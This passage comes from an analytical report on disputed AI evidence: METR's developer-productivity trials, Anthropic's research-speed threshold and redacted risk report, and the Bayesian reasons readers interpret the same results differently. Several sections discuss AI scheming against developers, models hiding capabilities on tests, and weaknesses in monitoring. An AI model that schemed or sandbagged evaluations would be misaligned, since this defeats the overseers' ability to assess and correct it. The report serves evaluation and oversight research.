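METR's summaries also differ in tone. The February post called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the new data suggested that recent models "cause material acceleration". Both statements can be true, because someone can be fairly confident that AI helps without knowing how much. METR also relied on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how unreliable developers' impressions of their own speed could be.

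The case for some speedup is stronger than Bowley's objection implies, because the most serious known biases probably lead to an underestimate of AI's benefit. But knowing the direction of these biases doesn't make the 18% figure reliable, or show how large the speedup was for the people who stayed away.

### How horizons could grow while developers slowed down

The slowdown and the rapid growth of time horizons don't contradict each other. AI Engineer (2025), in notes on a METR talk, points out that in METR's horizon tests people work without AI and agents work without human help. The tests therefore don't measure how well people and agents work together. The developers in the trial also knew their projects very well and so worked much faster than the outsiders METR times for its horizons, which makes it much harder for an AI to save them time.

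Automatic scoring accounts for more of the difference. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted, without human help, 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects that had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. This result is roughly consistent with its time horizon of about an hour, so the tasks were not unusually hard by that standard.

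But when METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, they found none that a project could have used without further work. Mature projects require both adequate tests and good documentation. Even the four attempts that passed the automatic tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of those four had poor or missing documentation.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix one of the 15 attempts, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Repair time alone doesn't fully explain a slowdown. The original maintainers had needed about 78 minutes per task, so someone who started from the AI's attempt could spend 36 minutes writing prompts, waiting and reading without taking longer overall. To be 19% slower, they would have to spend about 51 minutes doing so.

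METR's estimates of the fixing time were rough and may be too low. Developers in the trial also lost time on attempts they later threw away, and one wasted at least an hour before starting again by hand. The developers were free to stop using AI, so poor code alone should not have slowed them down for long. For the slowdown to last, they must also have kept using it when it wasn't helping, which fits their mistaken belief that it made them faster.

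In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger test of AI-written code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written submissions and 47 human-written ones without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written submissions that their projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI submissions that passed automatic tests. The AI models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would, so better instructions or a second attempt might have fixed many of the problems.

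Even when AI makes programmers faster, code review can also limit how much their company gains. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers, but not the reviewers' own time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 companies, found that AI agents raised coding productivity. But reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the companies' software output did not rise as much.

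### The 2026 survey

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

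Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That spring, developers in the first trial believed AI had cut the time their work took by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but the measurements contradicted them. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is a good reason to treat their estimate with caution.

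It is unclear how much to discount the survey's threefold speedup. In the first trial, tasks with AI took about one and a half times as long as developers' estimates implied. If survey respondents were wrong by the same ratio, the actual speedup would be about twofold. If they instead overestimated the time saved by the same number of percentage points as the trial's developers, it would be about 1.4-fold. Nobody knows whether either correction still applies to newer tools and more experienced users.

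METR had other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for it.

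METR has also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on people's memories. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, analysed 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain.

Another randomised trial would need a different design. METR could pay developers more and keep the experiment short, so that fewer refuse to join. It could also set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce withholding, but even more developers might refuse to join.

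METR does not appear to have published a third trial by early December 2026. Its November assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic used no random assignment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team relied on internal data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees.

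## Anthropic's research-speed data as read by Anthropic and by METR

METR's trials measured how much AI speeds up individual programmers. Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to how fast the whole company's models improve, which is harder to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR read a private version of the report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

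### A threshold at twice the old pace

The threshold, part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic only has to expect that pace for the threshold to be met, provided the doubling plausibly comes from AI doing AI research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

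To apply this, someone has to choose a baseline. Suppose a company gained 15 points a year on some index in an ordinary period, 18 in its best period and 30 now. Its current pace is twice the ordinary one but only 1.7 times its previous best. There is also no clear date when AI began to contribute much. If the baseline includes months when AI was already helping, the later speed-up will look smaller than it should.

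### Just under two in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this threshold and other dangers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. It also said that AI made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI.

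Anthropic's private version was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic described a speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as about double.

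METR later gave its own main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, more than 40 times as wide as the gap between 1.97 and 2. The table shows what different estimates would mean if the August indicator were about equally uncertain and its errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Estimated speed-up | Chance that the true figure is above 2 | Verdict based on the estimate alone |
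|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 5% | Not crossed |
| 1.97 | 46% | Not crossed |
| 2.03 | 54% | Crossed |
| 2.60 | 95% | Crossed |

If a company announces only whether its best guess is above or below the threshold, its verdict would change between 1.97 and 2.03, although the evidence is almost the same, but not between 1.54 and 1.97, where the evidence is very different.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that it believed the guess was probably too high. But the public could not tell how close that guess was to 2. Under the rule-out standard Anthropic used for biological weapons in 2025, a guess just below 2 would have required it to act, because nobody could rule out a true figure above 2.

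METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, which ought to come before the danger.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

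METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

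*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

According to Brinsa, most of the METR team estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

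| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how the index should work. The range in the second row comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which can stretch or shrink the distance between two models on the scale. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint that capability scales have no fixed unit therefore matters here, because whether progress has doubled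 can depend on the choice of scale.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated how good its earlier models were, in which case the recent acceleration is smaller than it looks and 1.4 is probably more accurate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make the higher figure more credible. Comparing the companies' models on tasks that no developer had seen could test the second explanation.

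METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that colleagues used to skip some ideas that would take a day or two to build, but tested many more now that AI could help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

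If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. The pace has then doubled mainly because of AI, but AI alone has not quite doubled it. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared research with and without AI, while the threshold compares current progress with past progress. On METR's central figures, Anthropic could therefore have repeated in October that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even though it had met both conditions of its threshold.

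### The evidence Anthropic withheld

According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions, which cover most of METR's best evidence, were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

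METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can also see scores for several unreleased models on METR's chart of the index and refit the trend, but they cannot check the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, or METR's analysis of what might slow progress. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google can't be used to check either one, because they describe other companies.

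METR quotes an Anthropic researcher who favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the name of the factor. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR had good reason to dismiss it or whether it is the best argument against METR's conclusion.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, so it is hard to guess which conclusion would have suited Anthropic better. In August, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* had found the company's disclosures moderately reassuring, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access gives some protection against silent omissions, though that access depended on what Anthropic agreed to share. Mowshowitz later endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion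 that Congress subpoena the company.

Publishing everything might not have produced agreement. METR's team was not unanimous after eleven weeks with the evidence, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### A crossed threshold and very short timelines

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She treated METR's estimate of about 2 as enough to meet the first condition and relied on METR's withheld reasons for the second.

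Cotra then calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Effective compute grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and only algorithmic progress speeds up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

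Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers make the easy ones.

She pointed out that this is close to the result of an informal poll in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The match is weak support for her calculation, because staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and the programmers in METR's first trial had been badly wrong about their own speed. The calculation is also sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight is 70% instead of 50%, the range of four to nine falls to about 2.7 to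 4.8. If it is 30%, the range rises to between 10 and 39.

Kwa (2026) had reached a lower bound in July from a different starting point, Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, doubling labour in Cotra's simple model speeds up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, so a company could pass Kwa's bound and still be far below Anthropic's threshold.

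Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found METR's conclusion unsurprising. He thought it put Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing human researchers, might be less than a year away. Cotra wrote that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

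Timelines of under a year depend on the condition "if the acceleration compounds", which means that each improvement in the models must speed up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. If the pace doubles once and stays there, each year brings two years of progress at the old rate. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes a continued speed-up more plausible, but the index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and a research programme also depends on deciding which problems to work on.

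### A late arrival or a one-time jump

The blogger nostalgebraist was sceptical in a comment on METR's report, posted in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment noted that the best models' scores on the public Epoch index had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have given Anthropic the same speedup in late 2025 that it gave OpenAI a year earlier.

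This would explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's guess that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, unless the withheld evidence is weaker than METR thought. Both explanations could be right if better training methods raised the pace at first and AI assistance then sustained it. OpenAI's scores offer a test, because OpenAI also has very capable coding agents. If such agents are enough to double a company's pace, those scores should show a second acceleration, at least once they include OpenAI's unreleased models.

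dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. One showed a sudden jump when the Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later raised that figure to 1.69. A jump lifts the models' level without speeding up later progress, so part of the rise may not continue.

METR's data on unreleased models count against a jump with no lasting acceleration, but dprkay's combination of a jump and a lasting acceleration fits them well and is hard to distinguish from METR's main estimate. After a full year, growth at 1.9 times the old rate would be only about three months of old-pace progress ahead of growth at 1.63 times, and uncertainty in benchmark scores could hide much of that difference. dprkay ended up close to METR anyway, suspecting that the pace had recently reached about double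 the old rate but had been nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, Anthropic's "not yet" was right for most of the period its August report covered.

### Agreement that the risk was low

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times and has tended to accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of its own later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

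The August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, led to a similar split. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly quick and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

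Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with this conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

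Even when two readers reach the same verdict, their reasons matter because they affect how each reader will judge the next model. In an invented example, one reader thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that a model with that ability would be misaligned and get past the safeguards. Another reader puts those chances at 40% and 1%. Both estimate the risk at 0.4%. If the next model is clearly capable enough, the first reader's estimate rises to 20% and the second's to only 1%.

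METR's position is closer to the first reader's, so its agreement with Anthropic about the July models is weak evidence about their successors. The faster Anthropic's models improve, the sooner limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company could report a low risk again after the main reason for METR's agreement no longer applied.

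## Why the same result moves readers by different amounts

METR and Anthropic agreed about the July models for different reasons. In most of the eight disputes, though, people drew different conclusions from the same results, partly because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule shows how far apart different starting beliefs can leave even people who reason well.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

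Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new result should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test result is three times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is harmless. For someone who thought there was a 1% chance of danger, the result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who started at even odds ends up at 3 to 1, or 75%. The first person will probably call the result unimportant and the second will call it alarming, although both used it correctly.

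More evidence should eventually bring their estimates together. After five independent results of the same strength, the person who started at 1% would be at 71%. But capability results are often far from independent. A model that can reproduce facts from the scientific literature will do well on every biology question set, so five high scores may provide little more evidence than one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers tried this kind of weighing on Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not yet scheme, meaning work secretly against their developers. Two of the reviewers assigned likelihoods to the evidence and found the exercise valuable because it made them examine each item from different angles. The numbers themselves were not directly useful, because they were highly subjective, the items of evidence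 overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would hold once people were using the models.

### Disagreement about what a test measures

People who agree on a score can therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

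Knowing whether the virology questions test practical help or knowledge of the literature is like knowing who is playing white. Suppose a model able to coach a beginner would outscore experts 95% of the time. A model unable to coach would do so 20% of the time if the questions test practical help, but 90% of the time if they test knowledge of the literature. A reader who is 90% sure that the questions test practical help should use a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, while one who is 90% sure that they test knowledge of the literature should use about 1.1. If both readers began 50% sure that the model could coach a beginner, the same high score would raise the first to 78% and the second to 53%.

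A result can even move two careful readers in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example, a model that can coach a beginner scores below experts 5% of the time, and a model that cannot does so 40% of the time. A reader who starts with a 20% estimate that the model can coach a beginner would lower it to about 3% after seeing a below-expert score. But a reader who believes that a capable model would hide its ability might expect it to score below experts 90% of the time. The same score would raise that reader's estimate from 20% to 36%.

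Given the same numbers, a high score should lower the reader's estimate to about 4%, so evidence can reduce the worry even if it sounds unshakable. Anyone who would become more worried whatever the score has made a mistake, because the two possible changes must balance out on average.

Mixed evidence can also move people's views further apart. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't, and each group became surer of its own view. Psychologists usually treat this as bias. Jern and colleagues show that it could also be sound reasoning if people think that most experts disagree with them and that mistaken experts tend to produce unreliable studies. With their illustrative probabilities, a supporter's belief that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and an opponent's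 falls from 20% to 12%. Readers of the two biology studies of February 2026, a laboratory study with a null result and a computer-based study with a large effect, could have moved apart similarly if each thought the unwelcome study was less realistic.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the people in the experiment reasoned like this. When they simulated belief changes with randomly chosen probabilities, beliefs diverged in about 5% to 12% of cases, even though they included only the kinds of situation in which divergence is possible. So growing disagreement over shared evidence doesn't prove that someone is being irrational, but we shouldn't usually expect it.

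### A test of several assumptions at once

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that scientists cannot test a hypothesis in isolation, so when a prediction fails, they can't tell from the failure alone which of their assumptions was wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

The 2026 laboratory trial, for example, found no significant benefit to novices from using AI. Anyone who had expected a benefit had also assumed that the novices would use the models well, that the models were good enough and that the trial was large enough to detect the benefit. They could respond to the result by giving up any of these assumptions. Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that such trials might underestimate the help an attacker would get, because participants have less time and determination. They also warned that trials might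 overestimate it if researchers chose too simple a task or supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain.

The assumption a person gives up depends on what they believed before. Suppose two readers think there is a 50% chance that the novices used the models well. A null result has a 10% chance if AI can help a lot and the novices used it well, and a 90% chance otherwise.

| | Believer, before | Believer, after | Doubter, before | Doubter, after |
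|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can help novices a lot | 80% | 69% | 20% | 12% |
| The novices used the models well | 50% | 22% | 50% | 45% |

The believer mostly blames the way the novices used the models, while the doubter sees little reason to. The believer's response follows from Bayes' rule, but it becomes an excuse if the believer never checks whether that explanation is right. Researchers did check, by going back to the participants' transcripts.

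### Four steps to an attack

Threat models have a similar effect. Suppose an attack requires knowledge, materials, bench skill and delivery. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real attack.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.5 | 0.5 |
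| Bench skill | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of success without AI** | 0.625% | 0.125% |
| **If AI raises knowledge to 0.5** | 6.25% | 0.125% |
| **If AI makes knowledge certain** | 12.5% | 0.25% |

When AI raises knowledge to 0.5, Reader A's estimate rises tenfold. Reader B's stays the same, because B thought attackers already had that much knowledge. Even perfect knowledge could only double B's estimate. If AI instead raised bench skill to 0.1, B's estimate would rise tenfold and A's would not change.

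A high score on virology questions will worry someone who thinks like A, while someone who thinks like B will wait for a laboratory trial and may have found the 2026 result reassuring. But the transcripts suggest that B may have attributed too much of the difficulty to bench skill and too little to knowledge, since many cloning failures began with a bad design.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to hacking. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events and conditions with probabilities attached. Capability tests help people estimate only some parts of the diagram, so they give partial evidence about the overall risk. AISI's early tests, for example, provided a lot of evidence about taking over a weakly defended computer network but almost none about getting past a security team.

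Testers could make such disagreements easier to see by stating which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that without this information, nobody can reliably interpret a result or compare it with results from other experiments. The proposal requires only a common way of describing attackers, so organisations that worry about different attackers wouldn't have to adopt a common threat model. A and B would then see that they disagree about knowledge and bench skill, although they would still need evidence to find out who was right.

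### The same belief and different decisions

Two people who agree on the probability of danger may still disagree about what to do. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is the cost of adding safeguards to a harmless model. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, which is the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model without those safeguards. Adding them has the lower expected cost when

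p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1%. If it would be only four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%. So if two people both put the probability at 10%, the one who accepts the first ratio should adopt safeguards and the one who accepts the second should not.

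This explains much of the argument over "cannot rule out" and "not shown". Suppose people rule out a danger when its probability is below 1% and consider it shown above 95%. At any probability in between, the danger is neither ruled out nor shown. A company that says it cannot rule out a danger and a critic who says nobody has shown one may therefore agree about the evidence. Ho and Berg accepted both statements about Claude Opus 4.

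Both standards can make a test almost irrelevant to the decision. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. In the example above, a low score on the virology questions reduced the probability of danger from 20% to 3%, but someone with a 1% cutoff would still add safeguards. A second, independent low score would reduce the probability to about 0.4%.

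A developer who acts only on statistically significant results can miss real effects. The 2026 laboratory trial, for example, had about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success.

The right cutoff also depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If attackers can switch to an open-weight model, one company's safeguards may prevent only a tenth as much harm. M then falls from 99 times F to 9.9 times F, and the cutoff rises from 1% to about 9%. So someone could think a model is very dangerous and still reasonably object to restricting it.

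Anthropic in effect used a cutoff of about 50% when it reported its best guess about the pace of its research. This makes sense if a missed crossing is no worse than a false alarm, but an early warning needs a lower cutoff.

### What happens when many analysts use the same data

People can also disagree about what the data show. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds.

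The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position and height. Some teams may also have taken the question to be about the overall difference in red cards, and others about the difference between players who were alike in every other way.

Team leaders' initial beliefs explained little of this variation. Their correlation with the teams' results was only 0.14, although with so few teams the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 0.49. Differences in expertise and in the quality of the work, as rated by other analysts, did not explain the variation either. Team leaders' beliefs after the analysis matched their results better, which suggests they had learned from the data. Their opinions also moved closer together after the teams discussed one another's work.

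It is less clear how analysts' political views affect their findings. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 71 teams that had used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and five choices in the design of the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the gap. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that the gap was no longer significant once they corrected the error. Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

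Researchers can run a cleaner experiment with AI models, because they can change an AI analyst's instructions and keep everything else the same. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026) gave AI analysts the data from METR's first developer trial and asked whether AI assistance had made tasks take longer. The share who answered yes differed by 66 percentage points between analysts told to be sceptical and analysts told to find as much support for the hypothesis as possible by any means. Telling an analyst only that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made little difference.

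Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could substantially change an analyst's results. They gave each AI analyst a short opinion on a disputed question, such as whether coffee is healthy, and told it to be rigorous. Analysts with opposing opinions tended to report different effects, and 86% of the reports passed a review for major errors. Each analyst tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The gap between opposing analysts was close to zero after the first round and grew over later rounds. This may explain why Bertran and colleagues found a smaller influence of belief, since an analyst who tries more models has more chances to favour a belief.

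The danger is greatest where people can choose from many reasonable analyses and report only one. Marcus and OpenAI, for example, disagreed over which test to apply to the GPT-4 data. When METR assessed Anthropic, it reduced this danger by publishing estimates from several analyses. The many-analyst studies do much less to explain the virology dispute, in which people accepted the same scores but disagreed about what they implied.

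### Publicity and reassurance

Critics often attribute a company's reading of its own results to its interests. Some, like Gebru and Bender, treat alarming statements as publicity, while others, like Ho and Berg, suspect companies of playing down danger to avoid extra safety work. Ho and Berg noticed that OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini, although this could also reflect haste or a change in how the company reports its tests.

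Companies have real incentives to seek publicity and to reassure people, but a critic can use these incentives to dismiss anything a company publishes. If Anthropic calls a model dangerous, the critic can call that publicity, and if it says that AI has not yet doubled its research speed, the critic can call that reassurance. Because this explanation fits any announcement, it can't help anyone work out which announcements are true.

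Readers do better to treat a company's announcement of a danger as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the company would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were real. If it would also do so 10% of the time when the danger was not real, the likelihood ratio is 9. If it wanted publicity and would do so 60% of the time when the danger was not real, the ratio falls to 1.5. Suspecting that the company wants publicity therefore makes the announcement much weaker evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely than it was before the announcement.

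By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more weight, as when METR led with the slowdown in its first developer trial. Company announcements are usually harder to judge. For example, restricting Mythos Preview brought Anthropic attention but also kept it from selling the model widely.

Motives matter less once outsiders can run their own tests. AISI's results support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking networks, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by saying so. Motives matter more for Anthropic's claims about its research speed, which outsiders cannot check in the same way. Critics and rival companies also have reputations or products to protect, so it makes sense to judge their claims by the same standard.

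### The main source of each dispute

The table groups the disputes by what seems to have divided the two sides most. Prior beliefs have no row because they affected all eight disputes. Some placements are debatable. For example, the laboratory trial could go under statistics because its results were so imprecise. It is under threat model because even a precise null result for beginners would not have satisfied people who worry about attackers with some training.

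| Main source | Dispute | What people disagreed about | Also important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects compared | Claude Mythos Preview | Two versions of the model, and finding flaws or exploiting them | Threat model |
| Different objects compared | Time horizons and timelines | METR's tasks or companies' own work, and Anthropic or its rivals | Construct validity |
| Statistics | GPT-4 and biological threats | Whether to correct for many comparisons | Standard of proof |
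| Statistics | Developer productivity | How far missing developers and tasks distorted the follow-up | Different objects compared |
| Construct validity | Virology questions | Whether good answers mean practical help | Standard of proof |
| Construct validity | METR's time horizon | Whether human time on test tasks measures ability at real work | Statistics |
| Threat model | Laboratory trial with novices | Which attacker matters, and which step stops them | Statistics |
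| Standard of proof | Anthropic's research speed | Whether to report a best guess or a plausible crossing | Construct validity |

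## Forecasts stated before the result

After Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, people who had expected AI to help novices could blame the models, the participants or the size of the trial. Nobody could tell whether they would have raised the same doubts about a result they liked. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, and is stated before anyone knows either outcome. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance if novices with AI do twice as well, and 10% if they don't, can still change their mind about the trial later, but others will see the change and can ask for a reason.

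Critics of a test can make such forecasts too. In the comments on an article in Transformer, a reader asked a critic of METR's time-horizon chart to write down how far the trend would carry over to other kinds of work. The critic replied that "the proper update is zero" and made "no promises" about concrete predictions. This is a clear position, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1 for any horizon METR might publish, so anyone who holds it can't later cite a flattening of the same chart as evidence that AI has slowed down.

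### What makes a forecast informative

A useful forecast needs a clear resolution rule specifying what will be measured, who will publish the result and by what date, and what happens if nobody publishes it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions to check along the way. The essay had to supply its own definition of "powerful AI" before estimating the chance at about 6%.

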